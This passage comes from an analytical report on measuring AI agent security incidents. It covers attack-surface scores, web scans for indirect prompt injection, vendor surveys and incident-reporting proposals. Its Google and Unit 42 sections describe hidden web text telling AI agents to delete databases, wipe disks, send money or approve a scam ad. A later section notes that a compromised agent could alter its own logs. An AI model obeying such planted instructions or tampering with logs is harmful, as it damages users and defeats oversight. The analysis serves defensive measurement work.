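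Because of the evidence points, a product's score depends partly on how closely researchers have examined it. An agent rated 3 on every factor, with no published attacks, scores 6.0. If a researcher then publishes a serious CVE affecting its tool execution, a factor weighted at 15%, the score rises to 6.6, even though the flaw was already there. Average scores could therefore rise from one edition to the next just because researchers had examined the same agents more closely. Neelou and colleagues warn buyers to treat a clean record as a sign that nobody has looked for flaws.

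The minimum score of 4.8 for agents with the trifecta also hides most of the variation at the lower end. AIRQ calls an attack surface small if it scores below 5, as 49 of the 100 agents do. At least 47 of those have the trifecta and must score between 4.8 and 5, so nearly half the agents have almost the same score.

The project's headline number, the AIRQ Score, is even less suitable for tracking attack surfaces. It combines A with B, the damage a hijacked agent could do, and D, the strength of its defences from 0 to 15:

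AIRQ Score = B × (A × D/7 + 5) / (A + 5).

A higher AIRQ Score is meant to be better, because the score is designed to favour powerful agents whose defences match their power. If an agent has B = 6 and D = 9, and its attack surface grows from 5 to 8, its score rises from 6.9 to 7.1. With weaker defences (D = 4), the same growth lowers the score from 4.7 to 4.4.

Later editions could provide a time series for A, but only if the scale stays the same. It has changed once already. A weighted average of 3 now gives an attack surface of 6.0, but the previous version's formula would have given 7.5.

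### Hostile text on the web

In April 2026 Google reported on a search for indirect prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive of monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion web pages each. Google first searched for typical phrases, such as instructions addressed to any AI reading the page. It then used Gemini to assess the intention behind each passage and whether it looked out of place, and people reviewed the results. These later steps filtered out articles and research papers about prompt injection, which made up most of the initial matches.

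Many of the remaining passages were pranks, such as hidden text that told an AI assistant to change its tone. Some website owners wanted assistants to recommend their business, and others wanted to keep AI agents away. One tried to send agents to a page that never finishes loading. Google classed instructions as malicious if they were meant to steal data or to damage the user's computer, for example by deleting every file. It found only a few meant to steal data. Most of the writers seemed to be experimenting or joking, and Google saw little sign of the advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025.

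The number of detections in the malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. If it kept growing at that rate, it would double about every seven and a half months, and over a year it would grow by a factor of

1.32⁴ ≈ 3.04.

A threefold rise in a year would be alarming, but two readings can't support that forecast. Google gives only the percentage, which could describe a rise from 50 pages to 66 or from 1,000 to 1,320. If hostile pages appeared independently of each other, an approximate 95% interval for the ratio of the two counts, a and b, would be

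(b/a) × e^(±1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b)).

| Invented counts | Growth factor over three months | The same rate over a year |
|---|---|---|
| 50, then 66 | 0.91 to 1.91 | 0.70 to 13 |
| 1,000, then 1,320 | 1.22 to 1.43 | 2.2 to 4.2 |

The smaller counts are consistent with anything from a 30% fall over the year to a thirteenfold rise. The larger counts give a much narrower range, but that range is too narrow because hostile pages don't appear independently, since one person can add the same line to every page of a large site.

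The snapshots also vary in size. If Google didn't adjust its counts for this, it would report 50% more hostile pages in a snapshot of 3 billion pages than in one of 2 billion, even if such pages were equally common in both. Google scanned several snapshots but published only the overall change, so the rise could have been steady or could have come from a single month.

Other companies have since reported more cases, but these don't extend Google's series. A third reading would require applying Google's filter to a later snapshot. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* covers a report that Forcepoint published in the same week as Google's. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* reports that Zscaler found two campaigns, one of which used fake software documentation to run a payment scam.

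### Unit 42's twelve cases

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published twelve cases from its own monitoring in March 2026.

| Severity | Cases | What the pages told AI systems to do |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 3 | Delete a database; wipe a disk and crash the computer; reveal a company's contact data |
| High | 5 | Recommend a fake betting site; buy a subscription; buy running shoes; make a donation; send $5,000 |
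| Medium | 2 | Rate a job candidate as extremely qualified; write only praise for a spa |
| Low | 2 | Produce irrelevant output; print "cabbage" five million times |

Unit 42 rated severity by what the attacker wanted, because it had little information about which attacks worked. A hidden line telling an agent to delete its database is therefore rated critical even if no agent would follow it. Across all detections, the most common aim was irrelevant output, at 28.6%, followed by data destruction, at 14.2%. The post doesn't give the total number of detections.

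Its most elaborate example, separate from the twelve, is a page selling "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page contained 24 attempts to make an AI ad reviewer approve the scam. Some of the text was invisible, some was encoded for the browser to decode later, and some repeated the instruction in several languages. Counting injected prompts instead of pages would give this page 24 times the weight of a page with one prompt, so the choice of unit matters here as well. About a quarter of the pages Unit 42 detected had more than one prompt.

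Unit 42 concludes that attackers are "actively" weaponising the technique, while Google describes limited sophistication. The difference may come partly from how they searched. Google looked for known phrases in mostly static pages, so it could easily miss more sophisticated attacks, such as text that a page assembles after loading or disguises with invisible characters. But many of Unit 42's cases were simple too, with 37.8% of the injections it detected in plain, visible text.

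Neither scan shows that any agent obeyed the instructions it found. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of an attack like the one on the glasses page fooling an ad-checking system in actual use. A page can stay online for months without any agent reading it, or thousands of agents can read it and ignore the instruction.

Straiker counted successful attacks, but only in its own tests. SecurityInfoWatch reports more than 1,700 successes across thousands of test scenarios. Of the successful attacks on office and browser agents, 91% leaked data without alerting the user, and 36% of those on coding agents let the attacker run code on the developer's machine. Like Ox's percentages, these leave out everything that didn't match, in this case the failed attacks. If 100 out of 10,000 attacks succeeded and 91 of those 100 leaked data silently, the published figure would be 91%, but an attacker's chance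 of silently stealing data would be 0.91% per attempt.

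## How far can vendor surveys be trusted?

Companies may know of agent incidents, such as a leaked file or a deleted customer table, that don't appear in any catalogue, vulnerability database or scan. Security vendors try to learn about these incidents through surveys. In surveys published since late 2025, the share of organisations reporting trouble with an agent ranges from 20% to 98%. Most of that spread probably comes from differences in who answered and what the questions covered.

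### From sponsor to press release

A company that sells protection against a threat usually pays for the survey of that threat. It hires a research firm or professional body, often has a say in the questions, and announces the results. In April 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, released two such surveys five days apart. Zenity commissioned *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations*, and Token Security commissioned *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments*. Each sponsor helped write its questionnaire.

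The researchers then often recruit respondents from a panel (a pool of people who have agreed to take surveys) and screen out those who don't fit. For Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026*, the research firm Apprize360 surveyed 292 executives, chosen by role, and 492 office workers.

How a survey screens its respondents can largely determine its result. In a study by Economist Enterprise, with support from the data-security company Rubrik, 98% of more than 800 respondents had seen a "disruptive agent-related incident". All of them ran agents in live systems, so the figure is a share of agent users, not of companies in general. The study is carried on the website of AAP, an Australian news agency.

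The 20% comes from NeuralTrust's *The State of AI Agent Security* (2025), which reported that one in five organisations had suffered an agent-related breach. NeuralTrust sells agent security too, so a sponsor's interest doesn't always produce a high number. But 46% of its 164 respondents had not started using agents, according to the full report, NeuralTrust's *The State of AI Agent Security 2026*. If all the breaches happened at the other organisations, the rate among those was

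0.20 / 0.54 ≈ 37%.

Only 14% of the respondents had agents in production, but 20% reported a breach. Some of the breaches must have happened in pilot projects, or some respondents counted systems that were not agents. The cost figures are based on even fewer answers. About 33 of the 164 organisations reported a breach, so the 13% of those that expected losses above $10 million are about four companies.

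These surveys are entirely self-reported, and the answers depend on who fills in the form. In a survey by the Ponemon Institute, 65% of top executives but only 35% of staff said their organisation had controls for agentic AI, according to ASIS International's *5 Survey Takeaways About Agentic AI Risk Management*. Answers also change when a question becomes more specific. Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (2026) reports that in a survey of 1,100 people for the security company Illumio, 84% said they could see how AI systems access data and other systems, but 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes.

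Some answers are hard to reconcile. In a survey by ServiceNow, which sells software for managing agents, 76% of organisations said they had a complete, current map of every agent's access, but only 57% had a full record of every agent in production. At least 19% of the organisations must therefore have claimed a complete map without having a full record, even though a company can't map the access of an agent it doesn't know about.

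HiddenLayer, which sells security for AI systems, wrongly described 31% of organisations as "over a third" in its press release (HiddenLayer, 2026). The release gives the sample as 250 IT and security leaders, but the web page for the same report, HiddenLayer's *AI Threat Landscape 2026* (2026), advertises research from more than 500 security professionals. The larger number might include people whom HiddenLayer consulted in some other way, but the page doesn't explain it.

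### One in eight and 88%

Four results from 2026 measure different things, although they appear to describe the same problem. ITPro's *88% of UK firms have had an “agentic security incident”* reports the UK results of ServiceNow's survey, and ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own* covers a survey by Salt Labs, the research arm of the security company Salt Security. Help Net Security's *Enterprises are racing to secure agentic AI deployments* reports Cisco's figure.

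| Survey | Respondents | Result | Share of what? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenLayer | 250 IT and security leaders | One in eight reported AI breaches involved agents | Breaches |
| ServiceNow | Senior security and technology leaders (UK number not reported) | 88% had an agent-related security incident in the past year | UK firms |
| Salt Labs | Over 380 security and technology professionals | 49.8% confirmed or suspected an unintended, unexpected or unauthorised action by an agent | Respondents' organisations |
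| Cisco | Not reported | 29% were prepared to secure their agents | Organisations |

Most of these vendor surveys come with little published detail about their methods. According to the short method note in its release, ServiceNow questioned more than 3,700 people at vice-president level or above in 20 countries, 97% of them at organisations with annual revenue of at least $250 million. The note doesn't define "incident". HiddenLayer's release doesn't explain how the company found its respondents, when it questioned them or how it worded the questions. Help Net Security reports Cisco's 29% figure without the sample size or the question asked. NeuralTrust, by contrast, publishes the wording of its questions alongside the number of people who answered.

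HiddenLayer's one in eight and ServiceNow's 88% can both be true, because the first is a share of AI breaches and the second is a share of firms. For example, among 1,000 firms, 880 might have had some incident with an agent, mostly small ones such as an agent opening a folder it shouldn't have. Eighty of the firms might also have had one AI breach each, with ten of those breaches involving an agent. ServiceNow would then report 88% and HiddenLayer one in eight, although only 1% of the firms had an agent breach.

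The share of breaches that involve AI agents is an awkward measure of growth because it also depends on the number of other breaches. If agents were involved in 10 of 80 breaches one year and 10 of 40 the next, their share would double with no increase in agent breaches.

ServiceNow's figures barely vary by country. The worldwide share reporting an AI agent incident is 90%, and Mint's *Majority of Indian firms hit by AI agent incident* reports 92% for 500 security leaders in India. This agreement suggests that the questionnaire gives consistent answers, but a loose definition of "incident" would inflate all the figures.

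### What counts as an incident

A survey's headline figure can depend heavily on what it counts as an incident. Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* reports on a survey of 202 people by the research firm EMA for Cequence, a security vendor. The 65% consists of 29% whose organisations suffered a measurable impact and 36% who caught a near miss before it did material harm. Without this breakdown, the survey would appear to have found more than twice as much harm.

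Other surveys publish only a figure that combines incidents with warning signs or near misses. Illumio's headline result is that three in four organisations had a security issue "or warning sign". *Internal AI systems emerge as top breach risk* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that 85% of more than 1,800 respondents to a survey by security company ExtraHop had experienced incidents, data exposures or near misses.

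Salt Labs' 49.8% includes suspicions as well as confirmed events. The survey doesn't separate them for agents' actions, but it does for another question, on MCP servers that were unauthorised, misconfigured or unknown to the IT department. A third of respondents had found one, and 54% had confirmed or suspected one. If suspicion inflated the figure for agents' actions in the same proportion, the confirmed share would be

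49.8% × 33/54 ≈ 30%.

ITPro's article on ServiceNow later reported that nearly half of Salt Labs' respondents had "observed" such an action, without mentioning that the figure included suspected cases.

Comparing different vendors' surveys over time can give implausible results. Help Net Security's *AI agents have access to key data across the enterprise* (2025) covers a SailPoint survey, later an entry in the OECD's monitor, in which 80% of companies reported unintended actions by agents. Salt Labs' figure in October 2026 was 49.8%, which would suggest that agents' misbehaviour had fallen by 30 points in about a year and a half. In the SailPoint survey, a much smaller share, 23%, reported something closer to an actual attack, saying that someone had tricked their agents into revealing credentials.

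Of these surveys, 1Password's comes closest to asking about indirect prompt injection. 1Password, which sells password and credential management, surveyed 1,000 security and engineering staff at large US firms. Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* (2026) reports that 47% of the developers surveyed had seen an agent take an unintended action after following instructions buried in a web page, document, email or tool output. In Wang and colleagues' collection, only 2 of 72 harmful incidents were prompt injections.

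Both results could be right. A developer whose agent reads an outdated setup guide and installs the wrong package could truthfully answer yes to 1Password's survey question, although nobody attacked the agent and the case wouldn't belong in an incident catalogue. The 47% figure is good evidence that agents often act on text they come across in their work, but it doesn't measure how often an attacker wrote that text.

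Some headline figures record what respondents expect to happen, and careful wording can't turn them into a measure of actual incidents. Arkose Labs, a fraud-prevention company, found that 97% of enterprise leaders expected a material security or fraud incident involving agents within 12 months. Unusually, it specified that "material" included financial loss, customer impact, operational disruption and regulatory exposure.

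### Sampling error, and errors it leaves out

If researchers draw n people at random from a large population and a share p of them answer yes, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

With 250 respondents and a result near 50%, the 95% margin of error is 6.2 percentage points. With ServiceNow's 3,700 respondents, it is 1.6 points. The margin for HiddenLayer's one-in-eight figure depends on the number of breaches, which its release omits. If respondents described 100 breaches, the margin would be about 6.5 points, so the share could be from 6% to 19%.

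HiddenLayer also reports that 76% of organisations called shadow AI, the use of AI tools without the employer's approval, a definite or probable problem, up from 61% in 2025. If the earlier sample also had 250 people, the margin for the difference is

1.96 × √(0.61 × 0.39/250 + 0.76 × 0.24/250) ≈ 8 points.

A rise of 15 points is well outside that range, so sampling chance is unlikely to explain it. A different mix of respondents still could. Suppose that in both years 90% of people at large firms and 50% at small firms saw a problem. Raising the large firms' share of the sample from 27.5% to 65% would move the total from 61% to 76% with no change in opinion within either group. Such a big change in recruitment seems less likely than a real rise in concern, but only a description of both samples could settle the question.

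Survey reports often apply statistics meant for random samples to recruited panels. EY (2026) states a margin of error of 4 points for an online survey of 500 security leaders, which is roughly the margin for a random sample of 500. Rapid7's *AI in the SOC* (2026) describes its 500 respondents as surveyed "at 95% confidence interval" but gives no interval. In either case, a margin of error would not show whether people worried about AI security were more willing to answer a survey about it.

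Two Cloud Security Alliance surveys show how large errors other than sampling error can be. In the survey for Zenity, run in September and November 2025, 47% of 445 respondents reported a security incident involving an agent in the past year. In the survey for Token Security, run in January 2026, 65% of 418 respondents reported an agent-related incident. Sampling error accounts for at most about 6.5 points of the 18-point gap, and a real change would have had to be very fast. Differences in wording and recruitment are likelier causes, so the two figures are poor evidence of a trend.

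### Breaches that companies miss or hide

Loose definitions and screened panels push reported figures up, but two of HiddenLayer's results suggest that some figures may be too low. In its release, 31% of organisations didn't know whether they had suffered an AI security breach in the past 12 months, and 53% admitted that they had withheld a breach report for fear of a backlash.

The "don't know" answers leave a wide range of possible breach rates. HiddenLayer's release doesn't give the split between yes and no, but if 40% of organisations had answered yes, 29% no and 31% "don't know", the true share with a breach could be anywhere from 40% to 71%, even if every definite answer was correct. The unknowns also make the one-in-eight figure less reliable, because companies may find it harder to notice a breach through an agent than one through an infected model file. In 1Password's survey, a network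 administrator described an outage that took a long time to trace because the company kept almost no logs of what its non-human accounts did.

The 53% who admitted keeping quiet about a breach is probably the more believable of HiddenLayer's results in one respect, because people rarely confess to something embarrassing that they haven't done. But it's unclear what the question covered. If it asked about AI breaches in the past year, then at least 53 of every 69 organisations that could say whether they'd had a breach had one and kept quiet about it, which would be a startling rate. The question may have covered a longer period or breaches of any kind, or HiddenLayer may have asked it only of organisations that had been breached.

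The 53% also cannot be used to correct a count of published incidents, because it is a share of organisations, not of breaches. It does not justify doubling AIR's total, for example. If 100 organisations had ten breaches each and 53 of them hid at least one, the share of breaches hidden could range from about 5%, if each hid one, to 53%, if each hid all ten.

Official UK figures also suggest that most breaches stay private. The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, found that only 40% of businesses that had identified a breach or attack reported their most disruptive one to anyone outside the business. Most of these incidents were phishing, and the median perceived cost was £0, so many firms may have had nothing worth reporting.

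### Adoption and readiness

People can answer questions about what they have installed more reliably than questions about what has gone wrong with it. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) reports on a third survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, of 228 IT and security professionals. Respondents' agents most often worked with internal applications (56%), online business software (49%) and cloud infrastructure (44%), and 35% had agents in the systems that build and release software. AIR has no data on tool access, so surveys can fill that gap. Asking similar people the same question every year would come closer to measuring the growth of attack surfaces than most counts of incidents do.

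The percentages in a single vendor survey are less reliable than changes between repeated surveys would be. In the survey of 228 respondents, 15% said their organisations used no agents in production. Ponemon's survey, published two months after that survey took place, found that 38% of organisations had fully or partly adopted agentic AI. The two figures can't both describe the same population of companies.

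Few vendors repeat their questions in a way that would help measure growth. Salt Security surveys its customers' industries twice a year, but the editions emphasise different subjects. The headline findings of the April edition, *As AI Agents Outpace Security, Most Organizations Face an Unsecured API Surge* (2026), concern flaws and incidents in programming interfaces, whereas the October edition led with agents' actions. Illumio found that 70% of organisations let AI take actions that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier. This finding describes a change, but it relies on respondents' memory of their own rules.

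Reported readiness depends on who sets the standard. Cisco's 29% is a self-assessment, and NeuralTrust found that 30% had mature safeguards. ServiceNow scored organisations in five areas of its own choosing and judged only 13% to have a defensible programme. In India, half of the security leaders had called their own arrangements "established". In the same release, ServiceNow recommends its own products for closing the gap.

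### What a random sample shows

DSIT's survey avoids several of these problems. The research company Ipsos drew businesses at random from a commercial database, telephoned most of them, and completed 2,112 business interviews between August and December 2025. It tested the new questions in 8 long interviews and a pilot of 22 more. The published questionnaire lets readers check what each answer means. DSIT weighted the results by size, sector and region to match British businesses. The weighting reduced the effective sample to 1,376, which gives a margin of error of at most 2.6 percentage points.

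The official survey found that 43% of businesses had identified a cyber breach or attack of any kind in the previous 12 months. ManageEngine, which sells IT-management software, reports 77% for the UK organisations in its survey. Business size explains part of the difference, since the official figure for large businesses is 69%, and 97% of British businesses with employees are micro or small.

The same survey shows that ServiceNow's 88% can't describe British firms as a whole. In late 2025, only 31% of businesses were using, adopting or actively considering any AI. Even if all of them had later had an agent incident, the share would be about a third of ServiceNow's. Adoption has grown since then, but hardly enough to close that gap. The 88% describes the large organisations that ServiceNow polled, but ITPro applied it to "UK firms" in its headline.

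Random sampling doesn't remove the errors that come from self-reporting. DSIT warns that businesses can only report incidents they have detected, that they may give answers that flatter them, and that those with the worst incidents may decline to take part. It now calls its cost figures "perceived" because many organisations don't track what an incident costs them.

The survey also provides little information about agents. DSIT added two questions on AI for 2025/2026, one on whether organisations use it and one on whether they have security practices to manage its risks, but neither is specific to agents. Ipsos had drafted a third, labelled "AIDEFENCE", but dropped it after the test interviews because the answers would have had limited use. Salivio (2026), in *UK cyber survey criticised over AI threat blindness*, reports that security specialists questioned whether the government's approach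 matched the scale of AI-driven threats. Many such specialists work for companies that sell alternatives to the government's approach, but the survey does have a gap on agents.

Adding a question on agent incidents to DSIT's survey would not immediately provide reliable figures. If 5% of British businesses ran agents, the effective sample would contain about 69 of them, and the margin of error on their answers would be around 12 percentage points. DSIT could narrow that margin by interviewing more large firms. Until then, the only surveys with hundreds of agent users are those that specifically recruited them.

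## What would turn these counts into a growth rate?

Even a survey with no errors would only count incidents, and the count can rise because there are more agents to attack or because more victims report what happened to them. To separate these causes, the number of attacks in a catalogue can be written as a product:

catalogued incidents = agents in use × attacks reaching each × share that succeed × share detected and disclosed × share admitted to the catalogue.

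The table gives an invented example.

| Factor | First year | Second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents in use | 10,000 | 40,000 | × 4 |
| Attacks reaching each agent | 4 | 6 | × 1.5 |
| Share that succeed | 1% | 0.5% | × 0.5 |
| Share detected and disclosed | 5% | 10% | × 2 |
| Share admitted to the catalogue | 50% | 50% | × 1 |
| Catalogued incidents | 10 | 60 | × 6 |

The catalogue grows sixfold, but successful attacks only triple, from 400 to 1,200. Because the number of agents quadruples, successful attacks per agent fall by a quarter:

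6 / (4 × 2) = 0.75.

An insurer that covered all the agents would face three times as many claims, while the owner of a single agent would be slightly safer than before.

Factors that stay constant cancel out, so we don't need to know what share of disclosed incidents a catalogue admits as long as its rules and searches don't change. But a mistake about a factor that changes can reverse the result. In this example, successful attacks per agent would have risen by half if the disclosure rate had stayed the same, but fallen by half if it had tripled. Knowing the number of agents is therefore not enough to tell whether each agent is becoming safer.

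The formula applies only to real attacks that succeed, so anyone using it with AIR would first have to remove accidents, failed attacks, and disclosures and demonstrations without a victim. AIR also gives a whole campaign one record, so it records a smaller share of successful attacks as campaigns get larger.

### Agents, tool calls, servers or organisations

Kumar and colleagues built AIR from public disclosures, so it has no denominator, meaning no count of the agents or runs that could have had an incident. Different denominators can give opposite answers about whether the rate is rising. Suppose again that successful attacks triple. The rate rises if the chosen denominator less than triples, and falls if it more than triples.

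| Denominator | Who can count it | Invented growth | Successful attacks per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents in use | Vendors and the companies that run them | × 4 | Down 25% |
| Tool calls | Vendors and tool operators, from their logs | × 12 | Down 75% |
| MCP servers | Anyone for public servers, only their operators for private ones | × 3 | No change |
| Organisations using agents | Survey researchers | × 2 | Up 50% |

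All four results are correct. A company that wants to know how likely it is to have an incident needs the rate per organisation. A developer comparing two versions of an agent would learn more from the rate per tool call, since a busier agent has more chances to go wrong. For indirect prompt injection, the best denominator would be the number of times an agent reads text that an outsider could have written.

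Agents in use are also hard to count because the number depends on the definition. An email agent might start five sub-agents for a single request and shut them down a minute later, which could count as one agent, six agents, or one more agent for every request. Tool calls are easier to define, but a vendor sees only the calls made through its own product, and an open-source agent on someone's own computer may send no usage data to its developers.

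MCP servers are the easiest to count from outside, and security vendors already count them in their scans, but the number of published servers doesn't show how many people use them.

Survey estimates of how many organisations use agents vary widely. Switching from NeuralTrust's figure for agents in production to the Ponemon Institute's for full or partial adoption would cut an estimated incident rate per organisation by more than half, even with the same number of incidents.

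A vendor could avoid much of this uncertainty by publishing monthly counts of tool calls and confirmed attacks for one product, so that both counts cover the same agents over the same period. The vendor would have to keep its detection method constant, though, and the attack rate for one product might not apply to others.

### Warnings from aviation and data breaches

Aviation has the same problem. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and others have voluntarily reported incidents to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). The *ASRS Database Report Set* (2008) warns that the several thousand reports a year of aircraft straying from their assigned altitude could be more than half of all such events or only a small fraction. Near-collisions could also seem more common in one area just because pilots there were more willing to report them.

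NASA allows one conclusion from the counts, which is that at least as many events happened as were reported to ASRS. This doesn't help measure growth, because minimum counts for two different years don't give a minimum rate of increase. If a catalogue records 100 attacks one year and 200 the next, the true numbers could still have fallen from 1,000 to 300.

ASRS's history includes real examples of several factors in the product changing.

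Disclosure changed in November 2009, when ASRS began to receive copies of reports that controllers had filed through a new confidential programme. *Voluntary Revelations* (Rosenkrans, 2012) reports that controllers had sent ASRS at most 1,689 reports in any year since 2001, but the new programme supplied 8,474 in 2010. It is very unlikely that controllers had five times as many incidents. Their direct reports to ASRS fell to 56 in 2011, so a count of direct reports alone would have shown a 97% drop from the peak.

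The share of reports admitted to the database also varies. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, puts it at less than 20%. Based on Rosenkrans's figures for 2008 to 2011, it appears to have been 13% overall but 22% for controllers' reports. If so, more reports would enter the database if controllers filed a larger share of them, even if the total number filed stayed the same.

An increase in flights probably explains much of a more recent rise in reports to NASA. General Aviation News' *More than 100,000 NASA reports expected to be filed in 2023* (2023) gives an expected increase of 52% over 2020, when the pandemic had grounded many flights. We can't tell whether flying became more or less safe without knowing how many flights there were in each year.

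NASA also tried to measure rates directly. According to General Aviation News (2009), it and the Battelle Memorial Institute surveyed more than 29,000 pilots from 2001 to 2004 about the hours and flights they had flown and the incidents they had seen. The same pilots therefore supplied both the numerator and the denominator. But many of the questions were badly structured or worded, and a committee of the US National Academies recommended against using the public data for rates or trends. A survey of companies that run agents could fail in the same way if it left "incident" undefined, even if its questions about the number of agents were careful.

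Computer security has a precedent in VERIS, a standard vocabulary for describing security incidents, which Verizon uses for a public database of disclosed incidents. The database's maintainers choose most cases at random but deliberately add healthcare breaches. These additions made up 0.8% of the cases listed under 2014 (30 of 3,885) and 26% of those under 2016 (516 of 1,996). A reader who didn't know this could mistake the maintainers' interest in healthcare for a rise in attacks on hospitals. The maintainers publish the figures so that users can correct for the selection. Similar figures would be just as useful for catalogues of agent incidents.

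Verizon publishes an annual report on data breaches, using records from many contributors. In one edition, it reports a maximum sampling error of 0.7 percentage points for incidents and 1.4 for breaches. Verizon says its sampling is also biased, because publicly disclosed breaches are more likely to be included than classified ones.

The FAA considers ASRS very effective for identifying hazards but advises against using the data for trends. A single detailed report can reveal a dangerous procedure, just as the record of the Replit deletion shows why a coding agent shouldn't have write access to a live database.

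### Estimating the incidents that nobody catalogued

The share of incidents that become public is the hardest factor to measure because it requires an estimate of how many stay private. Capture–recapture estimates that number from the overlap between two lists. Biologists use it to count fish by marking and releasing one catch, then checking how many fish in a second catch are marked.

Suppose one catalogue lists 200 incidents, another lists 150, and 60 are in both. The larger catalogue therefore contains 60 of the other's 150 incidents, or 40%. If it also contains 40% of all incidents, the total is 200 / 0.4 = 500. In general, the estimate is

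N = n₁ × n₂ / m,

where n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the lists and m is the number of incidents on both. The two catalogues contain 290 different incidents between them, so the estimate implies that another 210 are missing from both. The approximate 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(n₁n₂(n₁ − m)(n₂ − m) / m³) ≈ 82,

which gives a range of about 420 to 580.

This range accounts only for chance. The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. Catalogues of AI incidents break this assumption because they share sources. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a comparison of AI incidents with companies' financial filings, notes that incident databases rely on media coverage, miss unreported incidents and give too much weight to large, English-speaking companies.

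Suppose there were really 2,000 incidents, of which 500 reached the news, and both catalogues took their cases only from the news. If one caught 40% of the 500 and the other caught 30%, they would have 200 and 150 incidents, with

0.4 × 0.3 × 500 = 60

on both lists. The estimate would again be 500. It would be right for incidents in the news but would miss the other 1,500. Breaches that companies withhold, as many admitted to HiddenLayer that they had done, would be among those missing.

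The estimate falls further if one catalogue copies from another. Kumar and colleagues searched older incident databases when they built AIR, so some of its overlap with those databases comes from that search. If copying raised the overlap in the example from 60 to 100, the estimate would fall to 300. Kumar and colleagues also say that the duplicates they merged can't show how many events were never disclosed or never found. The duplicates are also concentrated in well-publicised cases if these cases attract more reports.

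Mistakes in matching usually raise the estimate instead. If researchers recognised only 40 of the 60 shared incidents, it would rise to 750. Such mistakes are likely, because catalogues divide events differently. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) counted 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database but 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the OECD's monitor. The OECD's entries include stories that combine several events, while the AI Incident Database sometimes groups closely related events under one title. Before measuring the overlap, researchers would have to agree on what counts as one incident and exclude cases that only one catalogue could include, such as AIR's demonstrations.

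More lists can help. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) starts from a record of which reporting systems covered each incident, when or where it happened, and how many people died. With three lists, a recorded incident can have one of seven patterns of coverage, from appearing on only one list to appearing on all three. Researchers have to estimate how many incidents appear on none. Three lists give more patterns than two, which lets researchers test whether particular pairs of lists depend on each other, but the estimate still misses incidents that could never reach any of the lists.

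The choice of statistical model also matters. In *Estimating Prevalence of Post-war Health Disorders Using Capture-recapture Data* (2022), six models applied to the same data gave estimates of 40 to 53 cases of ALS, a fatal nerve disease, among personnel deployed in the 1991 Gulf War. Correcting for missing cases also raised the rate among deployed personnel from 1.5 to about 1.7 times the rate among others, because a larger share of the deployed group's cases had been missed. A comparison between two years of agent incidents could shift in the same way if reporting was worse in one of them.

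Capture–recapture would work better with lists from different kinds of sources, such as a news-based catalogue and insurance claims from companies that run agents. Even then, the estimate would leave out incidents that nobody detected, because they can't appear on any list.

### What an incident report should contain

Better reports would make incidents easier to match and would show which tools were involved. In September 2026, Pustozerova and 24 colleagues from universities, companies and other organisations proposed a list of what to record when someone compromises an agent. The table applies the main items to the example of a planted email that makes an agent forward a user's tax documents.

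| What to record | In the email example |
|---|---|
| Execution trace, with messages and reasoning | Every step from the request for a summary to the forwarding |
| Data and memory, with every read and write | The stranger's email, and any note the agent saved from it |
| Available tools and their versions | The mail tool, and a file tool that the agent didn't use |
| Actual tool calls | The recipient, the attachment and the mail server's reply |
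| Identity and permissions | The agent acted through the user's own account |
| Delegation | The user instructed one agent, which passed the task to another |
| Autonomy | Whether the agent could send mail without approval, and whether it did |

Pustozerova and colleagues want separate records of what an agent could do and what it did, which would help to measure attack surfaces. If incidents involving the command line doubled, these records could show whether more of the compromised agents had a command line or attackers had become better at using it, which AIR can't show.

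Incident reports would still supply only the numerator of a rate. A company that logged every tool call so that it could reconstruct incidents later would also have the denominator, because its logs would include the calls that caused no trouble. It could publish the total number of calls alongside its incidents, which would give a rate without revealing what any call contained.

The detailed logs are themselves a risk because they can contain private messages, trade secrets and the tokens that agents use to log in to other services. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that if a company has to report incidents, an attacker might target it just to make it disclose confidential information. They therefore distinguish the evidence that a company keeps from the smaller amount that it discloses, but leave open how much it should disclose.

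Publishing only totals is safer, but it doesn't remove the risk. Suppose an authority publishes the total for a category only once it has ten reports. A company could file nine false reports, and if a total of ten then appeared, it would know that somebody else had reported an incident. This is a form of Sybil attack, in which one party pretends to be many. The false reports would also inflate the count.

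A compromised agent might also alter its own logs, and an attacker who knew what the reports covered could design an attack that left no trace in them. If a company used an agent to write or analyse its reports, the text of an attack could manipulate that agent too. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend making the records tamper-resistant, which would stop an agent from rewriting them but not from hiding something before it was recorded.

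Privacy measures can also make reports less useful for counting. NASA removes names, companies and exact times from ASRS reports, after which nobody can verify them. If every catalogue of agent incidents did this separately, researchers would struggle to tell which incidents appear in more than one catalogue, and capture–recapture estimates depend on that overlap. The catalogues' operators would have to match their reports before removing the details, or give each incident a shared random number.

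The proposal is preliminary. Pustozerova and colleagues don't specify which items should be mandatory, and they acknowledge that too much paperwork could itself cause failures. They cite European aviation rules as evidence that rules can require people to report without penalising them for it. Those rules combine mandatory and voluntary reporting with de-identification and protection from punishment. The FAA similarly offers limited immunity to people who report to ASRS within ten days.

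### What European law requires

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the authorities of the member state where they happened. A provider must report once it has established that its system caused or probably caused the incident, and within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

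Under the Act, an incident is serious if it leads directly or indirectly to one of four kinds of harm:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
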